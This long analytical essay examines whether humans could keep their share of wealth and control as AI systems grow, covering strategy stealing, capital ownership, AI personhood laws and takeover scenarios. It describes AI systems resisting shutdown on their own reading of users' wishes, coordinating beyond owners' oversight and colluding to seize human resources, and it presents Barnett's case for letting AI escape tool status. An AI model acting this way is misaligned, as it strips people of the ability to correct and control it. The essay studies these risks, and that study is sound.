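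How much this matters depends on whether the advantage repeats. If merging made the AI systems' 1% of resources 20% more effective once, their share would rise to only 1.2%. If merging let their resources grow by 12% a year while people's grew by 10%, the AI systems would have half of all resources after about 255 years. People would at least have plenty of time to notice and respond.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that small groups have less reason to fund things that benefit everyone. Suppose people start with 90% of resources and spend 5% of their holdings every year on preventing pandemics and wars. AI systems spend nothing on this but benefit from the protection. If the two sides would otherwise grow at the same rate, people's share falls to about 76% in 20 years.

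#### Spending on other things

People want holidays, comfortable homes and a quiet life as well as influence over the distant future. If they used a tenth of their 99% of resources to gain influence while AI systems used all of their 1%, the AI systems would have about 9% of the resources used for influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority might be able to take back by taxing savings.

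The loss happens only once if people set aside a tenth of their wealth and leave it to grow. If they consume part of their wealth every year, the loss compounds. Consuming an extra 3% a year would reduce their share from 99% to half in about 150 years, even if their investments did as well as the AI systems'. Moral limits could have a similar effect, because an AI without scruples might be able to expand in ways that people would refuse to copy. Dai suggested that it might even choose a strategy that causes great suffering precisely to stop people from copying it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

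Christiano's list also includes the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in simulations, and that influencing those might matter. This would make the best strategies hard to work out, but it wouldn't obviously give AI systems an advantage over people.

### Whether an AI that defers to people can compete

Dai's main objection is that the assumption conflicts with another aim of alignment, building AI systems that people can correct and control. Such an AI respects its user's wishes, including mistaken ones. Users may not foresee that a technology or location will be valuable in thirty years, while an unaligned AI plans for it from the start. An AI that waits for people to ask for a strategy also won't use one that is too subtle for them to understand.

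Christiano replied that the AI would not need instructions as specific as "start a car company". The user would want it to make money, keep the user in control of the company and its profits, or gain influence the user could direct later. A capable AI could pursue those aims with strategies the user would never have thought of.

Dai suspected that Christiano's argument used "the user's wishes" in two senses. The wishes seemed narrow, such as scheduling a meeting for Tuesday, when Christiano argued that the AI would be safe, but as broad as gaining influence when he argued about keeping up with rivals. Christiano answered that the relevant wishes are those people would have after careful reflection, and that the narrower examples described methods for training an AI rather than the final system.

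The clarification led to a new problem: an AI that followed a user's considered wishes might resist being switched off if it believed the user would want it to keep running after thinking the matter through. Christiano accepted that it may be safer to make AI systems obey such corrections in every case, even if people wouldn't prefer that on reflection. The problem matters for the share of control because people could keep legal title to 99% of resources while losing the power to reverse what their AI systems do with them.

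Dai also gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person can see that the program is gaining better positions, but knowing this doesn't help. The only way to keep up is to let another program choose every move with the sole aim of winning. Christiano generally answers this kind of worry by saying that alignment is supposed to provide a method of planning that works as well as an unaligned AI's. If it doesn't, the assumption fails for the first reason on the list.

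That answer is consistent, but most of the difficulty lies in what "aligned" has to mean. Many people would call an AI aligned if it merely followed instructions, but such an AI could still lose to a rival that plans further ahead. Christiano also conceded that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, even when a safe alternative existed.

### How far to rely on the assumption

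Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people then consider how it might fail. The assumption also gives alignment researchers an easier target. They would only have to make an AI as good as its rivals at gaining influence that people could use later, without giving it a complete account of human values.

Most readers who gave an estimate on the essay's page were more doubtful than Christiano. They estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four were above 50%. These readers chose to take part, so they may not represent researchers in general.

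Christiano points out that people with most of the world's resources could stop a minority from doing something dangerous, instead of matching every threat or reckless plan. They might ban a technology or shut down the AI systems that use it. This again requires them to agree with one another and to recognise the danger early enough.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, found it plausible that people would keep a 99% share if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves, but wondered how the world would reach that position. In the scenarios that worry Shah most, developers fail to solve alignment but deploy AI systems anyway, and the unaligned systems gain most of the resources. People would then be the minority, so Taylor's second theorem would no longer show that they could keep their share.

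## Whether owning capital preserves the human share

People could keep up with AI systems by owning them instead of copying them. Shareholders in a company run by AI systems could collect its profits without being able to do any of its work, just as landlords can collect rent without being able to build a house. If the law treats every AI as property and people own every company, all the income from AI labour belongs to people, even if nobody earns a wage.

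### Income without wages

The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, workers and capital (productive assets such as machines and factories) were each less useful without the other. A workshop with ten workers gains little from its thirtieth hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and workers' time became more valuable. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Once robots can do the workers' jobs, nothing forces the return down, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to rise to 100%.

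Suppose an economy produces $100 trillion a year, of which workers earn $60 trillion and owners of capital receive the rest. Automation then raises output to $1,000 trillion and wages fall to zero. If people own all the capital, they still receive all the income, which is now ten times larger. Labour's share would fall from 60% to zero without people as a group losing any income to AI systems.

Most individuals might still receive very little. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. By the formula for the effective number of holders, this is as concentrated as if 3% of households owned all the shares equally. The gap between rich and poor countries would also widen. Trammell and Patel cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who point out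 that poor countries have caught up with rich ones by putting underused workers to better use, which no longer works once machines can replace those workers.

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive and internationally coordinated tax on capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses their claims that labour's share will go to zero and that, if it does, such a tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Both claims matter a great deal to people without capital, but a tax that moves wealth from one person to another doesn't change the human share.

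Trammell and Patel also expect today's owners to become harder to displace. New companies currently make their founders and early employees rich, which stops old fortunes from taking all the wealth. They argue that this source of turnover will disappear "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". An AI that founded a successful company would enrich the AI's owners.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, his reply to the essay, that people in such debates often leave key assumptions unstated, including false ones. The most important assumption for the human share is that people will keep owning the capital.

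### How owners could lose ground peacefully

Sceptics of the optimistic case give five reasons why people could start out owning everything and still lose most of their economic power, without any theft or revolution.

One reason owning capital may not preserve the human share is that the valuable kinds of capital change. Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland, and landowners had a good idea of what each field would yield. Factories, canals and railways were riskier, but they earned more and could expand much faster. AI could shift value again, towards computing power, AI systems or assets nobody has thought of yet. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy.

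An investor who buys an index fund to avoid guessing which companies will grow may still lose share, because the fund covers established public companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution may come from new ones. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. Suppose a fund owns all the public companies, the other 81%. If public companies then grow fivefold and private ones fiftyfold, the fund's share falls to 30%. Some new companies also need so little outside money that investors never get the chance to buy in. For example, a founder who borrows enough for one factory may be able to pay for the next ten out of profits.

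The third reason is value leakage, the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers instead of existing owners. To prevent it, owners would have to charge each user of their capital exactly what it was worth to that user. Suppose people rent out three identical data centres to three AI-run businesses, which could earn $100, $70 and $30 a day from one centre each. The owners can't tell the businesses apart, so they set a single price. They collect the most by charging $70 a day, which two of the businesses pay, for a total of $140. The most productive business keeps $30, or about 18% of the $170 that the two businesses earn.

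Feudal landlords could take a larger share of what their land produced than landlords who rented to industrialists. A field's yield depended mostly on the field, and tenants had few other ways to live, so landlords could set the rent close to the whole surplus. Landlords knew much less about what a factory would earn on the same land, and industrialists were scarce, which gave them more bargaining power. AI systems may not have the advantage of scarcity, because software is easy to copy. If a thousand copies of the same AI entrepreneur compete for one data centre, the owner may be able to keep nearly all the profit.

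In both the index fund and the data centre examples, the human share of wealth falls only if an AI can keep what people lose. If the founders and the owners of the AI-run businesses are people, one group of people loses share to another and the total human share stays the same.

Another reason is that repeated leaks compound, and they compound faster when growth is fast. The last reason is that owners may have little control over the companies they own.

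### How quickly a leak compounds

Suppose newcomers take a fraction ℓ of the capital each time new capital replaces the old, and that they never lose any of it. If the original owners begin with a share *s*₀, then after *n* rounds their share is

*s* = *s*₀ × (1 − ℓ)^*n*

At 1% a round, the share halves in about 69 rounds. At 10% it halves in about 7, and at 50% in one.

This assumes that each round's new capital makes the old capital irrelevant. If the old wealth keeps its value and the total doubles, half of the wealth at the end of the round is new, so with a 10% leak the original owners lose only 5% of their share. The table compares the two cases, with the second case calculated one doubling at a time.

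| Part of new wealth that leaks | Rounds to halve the share if new wealth replaces old | Doublings to halve it if old wealth lasts | Years of doubling at 3% growth | Years of doubling at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 138 | 3,200 | 370 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 | 320 | 36 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.4 | 56 | 6 |

Faster growth doesn't change how many times the economy must double before an owner's share halves, but it fits those doublings into fewer years. The claim sceptics sometimes make, that owners must capture literally 100% of new value to keep their position, is true only over an extremely long time. If old wealth lasts and 1% of new value goes to newcomers, an existing owner's share would halve after about 138 doublings. The economy would then be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size, so this would probably never happen. If 50% went to newcomers, the share would halve within a lifetime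 even at today's growth rates. Sceptics guess that existing owners now capture less than half of new value, but today's newcomers are people, so their gains don't reduce the human share.

Wealth can also flow back. If people recover a fraction *r* of the newcomers' holdings every round, for example through taxes, their share doesn't fall to zero but settles at

*r* / (ℓ + *r*)

With a leak of 10%, people would end up with half of all capital under a 10% tax and 80% under a 40% tax. The human share is therefore not mathematically certain to fall, provided that people still control a government able to collect the tax.

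### The landed aristocracy

Sceptics often compare people's position to that of the European landed aristocracy, which had become a minor force in most industrial countries by about 1950. Around 1750, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics. Because industrialisation needed enormous investment, they seemed ideally placed to own the new economy.

Landowners' decline seems to owe a lot to the changing form of capital. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, much less than in the distant past, although including urban land would make the figure considerably higher. Suppose landowners began with half of all income and kept all their land while the economy grew twentyfold and land's share of income fell to 5%. Their income would double, but their share of total income would fall by nine-tenths.

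Few people at the time could have foreseen this. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo was mainly concerned with long-run land prices and rents, according to a passage from Piketty in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018). Ricardo had almost no statistics, and he feared that landowners would take an ever larger share of income, so an aristocrat who followed the best economics of the day might have bought more land.

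People disagree about how badly the aristocrats did. Some argue that the example supports the optimists, because the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others reply that this counts only the families who survived. The French royal family, the Ottoman caliphs and the Qing dynasty also entered the industrial age with great wealth, but revolutions or conquests removed them.

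The answer also depends on who counts as an aristocrat. England and Scotland had 322 peers in 1707, but Europe's nobles later in the century numbered perhaps 3 to 4 million, or around 2% of the population. A few hundred famous families could have stayed rich while most of the larger group lost their position. To settle the question, historians would have to follow typical landed families over several generations, including those that lost their titles. Even then, finding rich heirs would show only that some families had kept their money, and the nobility as a class could still have lost most of its share of wealth and power.

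According to Conversations with Tyler, Piketty's *A Brief History of Equality* credits the rise of equality to movements against aristocratic and colonial societies, not to deterministic economic forces. Pacific Standard's *The Dead Are Wealthier Than the Living* blames the Great Depression and the world wars for ruining people who lived on inherited wealth. Trammell and Patel add that many Western countries abolished fee tails, legal arrangements that kept estates within a family, one to two centuries ago, and that heirs periodically squandered fortunes. If politics, war and extravagance caused most of the decline in inherited fortunes, leakage explains less of it than the sceptics suggest.

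Aristocrats also did not unite to stop industry. Many gained from it, and some became industrialists. Similarly, people today could each benefit from handing more business to AI systems while the combined human share fell.

The comparison breaks down in one important respect. Industrialists could own factories from the start, because they were legally people. AI systems would need either that right or some way around the lack of it. More generally, owning capital preserves the human share of control only if three conditions hold:

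- AI systems hold no property of their own.
- States keep enforcing people's title to what they own.
- Owners can direct the managers of their property.

### Whether an AI can own anything

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Legal persons, which include both humans and companies, have rights and duties, such as owning property and answering lawsuits. In July 2022, Idaho enacted the first American law denying this status to AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee as the fourth to pass one. But the Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as still pending in June, along with bills in Ohio and three other states. Oklahoma's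 House of Representatives passed its version in March by 94 votes to 2.

Legislators' motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable. A Kentucky bill, for instance, would stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

As introduced, Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar an AI from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislature's official analysis. Any assets associated with an AI would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If an AI made $1 million by trading shares, the money would be that person's, even if the AI decided how to reinvest every dollar and the person never looked at the account. Under such a law, the human share of capital can stay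 at 100% when measured by legal ownership while falling towards zero when measured by who decides how the capital is used.

By contrast, Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, is considering giving AI agents a legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits under a regulator's supervision. Stan (2026) described the proposed entity, called an Artificial Intelligence Company, in *Delaware AIC*. On October 26, the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The state was still considering the plan in mid-November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, called transparency a big question.

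When an AI-run company owns property, the AI doesn't necessarily own it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) likens the Delaware entity to a limited liability company with a single member, the legal term for its owner. If the member is a person, that person owns whatever the AI earns. But if another AI-run company could be the member, a chain of such companies might never lead to a human owner, and value could pass permanently to AI systems. The human share therefore depends more on who may be a member than on whether an AI runs the company.

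Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Reports disagree about how much human involvement the bill required. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, found that it required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported in August that the original text had not required a responsible person, and that the government had agreed to add one.

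That responsible person could be a company, so the change might not put a human in charge. The proposal was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) reported that experts had warned Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

Limited liability makes AI entities risky even when people own them. In a paper featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that these entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business among many entities that each hold very little money. If a business with $1 million splits into 1,000 entities with $1,000 each, and one of them does $500,000 of damage, the victims could recover $1,000 instead of the full amount.

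*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that some scholars want corporate-style personhood for AI agents because it could give the agents a reason to behave safely and productively. An AI that owned property, for example, could lose it in court. The post also acknowledges that personhood could let AI systems accumulate resources legally, and it recommends that legislators avoid lasting commitments for now. Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI would lead in stages to human disempowerment, and they want natural persons (humans) to keep control of AI systems.

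Trammell and Patel's account of who ends up with the world's wealth gives some support to the worry that AIs could accumulate more than people. They expect wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to the plan. AIs that own capital would start with very little, but they might spend almost nothing on themselves, and Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may find commitment much easier than humans do. If AIs' wealth then grew even slightly faster than people's, it would eventually become larger.

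A ban in one state may not prevent this. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors respond to a tax by sending all new investment to a second country, that country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital as the first at annual returns of 5%, but no more than a year at 100%. Laws on AI ownership could move capital in the same way if companies that give their AI systems property are more profitable. An AI could also get around a ban by paying a person to hold assets in their own name and follow its instructions.

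### Whether states keep enforcing human title

Owning something is worth little unless somebody will stop others from taking it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he sees a contradiction between AI that dominates everything and property law that stays stable, and he considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world in which a few people hoard capital. His objection is strong against anyone who assumes that AI systems will be vastly more capable than people and free to act as they like. It is weaker if the systems obey their owners, because they would then help protect existing property rights. Armies and police forces, for example, would probably want AI systems that defend the current order.

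Other people may be a more immediate threat to owners than AI systems are. If 10% of households hold 93% of the shares, as in the American figures, most people would lose very little if the government cancelled those shares and issued new ones equally. Trammell and Patel think that redistribution might become easier under democracy, because governments would no longer have to reward hard work. Such redistribution would not change the human share, since it only moves capital from some people to others.

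Kulveit and colleagues raise the harder question of what would keep a government working for people it no longer needed. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expresses the same worry. Trammell and Patel accept that robotic armies could make revolutions much easier to suppress. But they argue that people can have power because they are able to destroy things, not only because production depends on them, and that a society could deliberately preserve enough of this destructive power for ordinary people to demand a say.

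They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit, and people who no longer do it can go to the gym instead. A society could likewise deliberately replace a lost source of power, but exercising at a gym doesn't put others at risk. A population that could threaten serious destruction would endanger itself as well as its rulers, and it is unclear how a society could allow one danger without the other.

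Some capital may also move beyond any state's reach. Trammell and Patel expect that new technology could make large amounts of capital productive in international waters or outer space. A person might hold a valid title to a factory on an asteroid, but if the AI systems running it stopped sending payments, no state could repossess it for them.

### Owners and managers

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that ownership of large American companies had separated from control. Thousands of small shareholders owned them, but managers ran them, and no single shareholder had much power to object.

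Part of the reason is that paying attention isn't worth shareholders' time. Suppose someone has $100,000 spread equally across 500 companies, or $200 in each. If a week spent studying one company raised its value by 10%, the investor would gain $20. A manager whose career depends on that company has far more reason and opportunity to learn how it works. Shareholders can usually prevent the worst abuses, but they decide very little of what a company does.

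AI managers could widen the gap between owning companies and controlling them. They might make thousands of decisions a day in industries that no human investor understands, and coordinate with AI managers at other companies. Human owners might then lose practical control long before their share of ownership fell. Dividends could keep arriving, so neither the owners' bank accounts nor the share register would show when they lost control.

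Optimists reply that alignment would remove the principal-agent problem, which exists because managers know things that owners don't and want things that owners don't want. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, and intent-aligned AI systems manage it. The owners' agents would then know as much as anyone else's and would have no interests of their own. The aristocracy never had this advantage, because its stewards, bankers and tenants all had families and ambitions. Aristocrats might have kept most of their position if the fraction of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them had matched the fraction of capital they held.

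The reply also answers much of the rest of the sceptics' case. Aligned AI systems could spot new forms of capital early, invest in private companies on behalf of small savers and estimate what each data centre user could afford to pay. The reply doesn't address violence, and it depends on aligned systems being as capable as unaligned ones, as strategy stealing also requires.

Owning capital also bears more on income than on control. Owners would keep the profits, but Aghion and Tirole's model implies that they would have little reason to keep checking their agents.

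An AI can be perfectly aligned with someone other than its owner. If AI systems that obey the chief executive replaced staff who might have resisted a bad order, shareholders would be in a weaker position. Shareholders could use their own AI systems to check the company's contracts and accounts, but only if the law or the company gave those systems access.

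## Whether a smaller share of a larger total is a loss

Suppose people direct all of an economy that produces $100 trillion a year. The economy then grows a hundredfold and their share falls to 5%. They now direct $500 trillion a year, five times as much as before. In general, if people start with everything and the total grows by a factor *G*, they direct more than before as long as their share stays above 1/*G*, which is 1% after hundredfold growth.

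This comparison shows that a smaller share is not a loss for people who want only things the economy can keep making more of, such as medicines, clothes and films, provided that the extra income reaches them and the population doesn't grow too fast. If ten times as many people divide the $500 trillion, the average person has half as much as before.

A family's income can also grow while rising prices leave it able to buy less. Suppose a family spends half its income on food and rent, which depend on the price of land, and half on other things. If its income rises fivefold, food and rent become twenty times as expensive, and other prices stay the same, its old purchases will cost 10.5 times as much, and it will be able to afford less than half of them. Growth figures for the whole economy might not show this, because they would include a lot of computing that the family never buys.

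### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but lose economic influence compared with AI systems, and rapid growth could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need. People who couldn't pay rent might still have more entertainment than ever, because virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind could stay cheap.

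Kulveit and colleagues argue that even an outcome in which people live comfortably would be an "enormous loss of human potential", because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources toward its chosen ends. But if the economy grew a hundredfold and people controlled 5% of it, they could devote five times as many resources to those ends as they do now. Whether they would have lost anything depends on what else could have happened.

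| Outcome | Size of economy | Human share | Amount humans direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Slow growth, people keep everything | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Fast growth, AI systems hold most of it | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Fast growth, people keep everything | 100 | 100% | 100 |

People in the third row are 4 units better off than today, but whether they have lost anything depends on what would have happened otherwise. If AI systems would work just as well without owning anything, the right comparison is the last row, and people are 95 units worse off. If the economy grows that fast only when AI systems keep much of what they produce, the realistic alternative is slow growth, and people are 2 units better off.

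*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a reason to think that people could profit from sharing some assets with AIs. It discusses "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and people could own. An owner might rationally offer the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. If an AI earns $100 when unpaid but $130 when it may keep a tenth, paying it leaves the owner with $117. The human share has fallen from 100% to 90%, but the owner is $17 richer. An intent-aligned AI wouldn't need this incentive, though, and competition between copies could push AI salaries down to the cost of running the software. Sharing on this scale seems unlikely to explain a fall to 5% by itself.

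Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible cultural future to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and spread it more widely, yet their cultures are marginal within the states they live in. Kulveit and colleagues say a similar outcome for humanity would not be obviously bad in itself, but would leave people less able to steer how culture changes. The comparison is also a warning about how a group can become marginal, since these peoples lost most of their land and many of their lives in the process.

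### The case for accepting a smaller share

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks a large fall in humanity's share could be acceptable and even good. He distinguishes peaceful disempowerment from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humanity loses most of its relative wealth, prestige and say in decisions, but AI systems don't kill people, take their property or strip them of all their rights.

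Barnett starts from the economic premise that the world is not zero-sum. Many European aristocrats prospered while their class declined, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. People and AI systems with very different aims could likewise both gain from trade.

The moral half of Barnett's argument compares AI systems to children. Adults let children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and sometimes become powerful, and people don't regard this as a defeat for the older generation. Barnett sees no good reason to deny the same freedom to a sufficiently sophisticated AI just because it isn't biological. Most people would be horrified if parents engineered children to exist only to serve them and rewrote the mind of any child who developed other wishes, and Barnett thinks that treating advanced AI systems purely as tools is uncomfortably similar. Barnett accepts practical reasons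 for caution, since people know much more about how children turn out than about how AI systems will.

The comparison with children is weak because developers can shape what an AI wants. If a company trained its AI to sign over everything it earned, giving the AI property rights would enrich the company instead. An AI might also plan and negotiate brilliantly without experiencing anything, in which case giving it resources might benefit nobody. Barnett answers that preferences matter in themselves, with or without experience, but many people would find that hard to accept of a program.

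### What people would have to trade

Barnett doesn't expect people to earn a living from their work. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human work) could make human labour worth less than the cost of staying alive.

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it does not determine how much each side gains. Suppose a person can still do work worth $2 a day, but food costs $5 a day because AI businesses have bid up the price of farmland. The person is better off selling the work than not selling it, but still cannot buy enough food to survive. A participant in the discussion of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that an AI able to force people to do what it wants would not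 need to trade with them.

Barnett replies that people could trade their land, businesses and investments instead of their labor, as retirees already do. This answers the objection about wages for anyone who owns enough, as long as they keep it. People who own nothing would still need someone else to support them.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues against the hope that AI systems would leave people alone because doing so would take so little of their vast resources. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. Similarly, an AI that wanted all the Sun's energy would have no reason to let Earth keep its small part unless it cared about something on Earth.

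Commenters replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much as $77. One added that people would only be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Both replies work only if AI systems care about people to some degree. Even then, they might not care enough to give up all the resources needed to keep Earth habitable, or they might care about some distorted version of humanity that actual people would hate. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows only that the size of the solar system can't protect people by itself, not how likely AI systems are to care.

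Mowshowitz allows that people could plan for a future they don't control and try to make it good, though this seems very hard. The chances of a good future look much worse if people lose control unintentionally. Barnett's peaceful version is closer to a planned handover, because it depends on laws that people would have to design while they could still enforce them.

### Goods that don't grow with the economy

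Growth can't increase the supply of some goods, such as land, very much. If a country has 100 units of land and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it, people with 5% of all income get 5 units, whether the economy has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

An extra unit of land is worth much more to people when they have too little to meet their basic needs than when they have enough. Suppose they need 4 units to feed and house themselves. If they fell from 100 units to 5, they would lose farms, forests and a lot of open space, but falling from 5 to 3 would cause a famine. Landowners are in a better position than tenants, because they can refuse to sell, or sell at the new price.

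Energy may be less of a problem in the long run. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for all of humanity, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food takes far more energy than bodies use, and people also want heating and transport, but their needs are small compared with the Sun's output. The danger is greatest while AI systems are rich enough to outbid people for energy but still get most of it on Earth.

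Status is different because no amount of growth can put everyone near the top. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call the pleasure people take in status "structurally scarce". Economists call things positional goods when their value depends on how much one has compared with others. Suppose someone is richer than 90% of 8 billion people. If 72 billion AI systems become richer than that person, he or she is richer than only 9% of the combined population, even after a fivefold rise in income.

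Whether a smaller share hurts people depends on whom they compare themselves with. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, yet players still compete fiercely for the human world championship. People may come to see the wealth of AI systems in the same way, and then their status would depend only on their position among other people. It is harder to disregard AI wealth when it comes to a house with a sea view, because an AI business could buy the site.

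### Security against those who hold the rest

In a conflict, the total drops out of the calculation altogether. In the contest formula with *m* at 2, a side with 5% of the strength wins with probability 0.3%, however large the economy has become. Its chances also don't rise in proportion to its share:

| Human share rises from | Chance of winning rises from |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.3% to 1.2% |
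| 45% to 50% | 40% to 50% |
| 90% to 95% | 98.8% to 99.7% |

An extra 5 percentage points of share adds most to a group's military security when the two sides are nearly equal. It makes little difference when one side is much stronger, so a group that has already fallen to 10% loses little more security by falling to 5%.

Most people's safety, however, doesn't depend on being able to win a war. Barnett points out that any individual is far weaker than everyone else combined but doesn't usually live in fear of them, because society enforces laws that protect individuals. Someone with a small share of power can be safe if others have good reasons to leave them alone.

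AI systems' reasons not to seize people's resources can weaken while people's share stays the same. Suppose people hold 5 units of resources, and AI systems expect to gain 4 units from trading with them over the years. Seizing everything would bring the AI systems 5 units but use up 2 in fighting, for a net gain of 3, so they do better by trading. Seizure becomes the better option if people have less to offer and the expected gain from trade falls to 1 unit, or if new weapons reduce the losses from fighting to 0.5 units. People hold 5 units in every case, so tracking their share would not reveal the change.

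One critic asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. They couldn't have, but they also never shared a legal system with humans, whereas AI systems might start out inside a human one and come to rely on its courts and contracts. An AI that let others rob people might reasonably worry about being robbed next. But AI systems could agree to respect one another's property and leave humans out. Human societies have often enforced contracts carefully within one group while taking land from another.

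### Self-government

Someone who is rich and safe may still object to having no say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. It also acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued about whether people could live well as the pets of AI systems. One thought being a happy pet was plainly better than being dead, and noted that many people today don't live by their own strength but still have lives worth living. Another said that human agency would no longer affect the course of civilisation, although individuals might have great personal freedom. Someone replied that human agency would no longer affect the course of human lives either. Being better than death is a very low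 standard, and the comparison leaves out other possible futures.

The value of self-government depends on which decisions people keep. Suppose a society makes 100 public decisions a year. Ten concern people's own towns, schools and medical care, and the other ninety concern things like the layout of AI factories. A citizen might value control over each of the ten at 9 points and each of the ninety at one-ninth of a point, for a total of 100. Keeping only the first ten, a 10% share, is then worth 90 points, while keeping fifty of the other ninety, a 50% share, is worth less than 6.

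For that citizen, the value of a well-chosen share levels off quickly. Luxembourg's people, less than 0.01% of the world's population, govern themselves without controlling what happens elsewhere. But local control is not enough if outsiders' decisions affect local people, as they would if AI factories changed the climate. Someone who thinks humanity should shape civilisation as a whole might value all 100 decisions equally, so controlling half of them would be worth half the points.

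People can also govern themselves while making few decisions directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. *How to Count AIs* relies on a similar idea in responding to the concern that A-corps would disempower people. It proposes redistributing money to people, especially those who lose their jobs to automation, and predicts that they would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. People could then direct 5% of the economy and nearly all of politics. That arrangement protects them only if economic power doesn't buy political power, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that it will.

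### Distant resources

The largest disagreement about the value of a share concerns resources that nobody can use yet. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming that nobody else used the rest for very good ends.

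Most people's intuitions level off long before that. The table compares the proportional view with an invented view in which *g* galaxies have a value of *g* / (*g* + 0.1), so a single galaxy provides most of the value.

| Human share | Galaxies | Value if proportional | Value if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way only | 1 | 0.000000005% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 2 million | 0.01% | over 99.99% |
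| 5% | 1 billion | 5% | over 99.99% |
| 100% | 20 billion | 100% | 100% |

A fall in the human share of control from 100% to 5% destroys 95% of the value that people could have created on the proportional view, but almost none of it on the other view.

A community could hold the proportional view without wanting more people, although the view can seem absurdly greedy. If it wants to survive for as long as physics allows and uses the same amount of energy every year, its lifespan is proportional to its resources. A community that could have lasted 10 trillion years with all the resources would last 500 billion on a 5% share.

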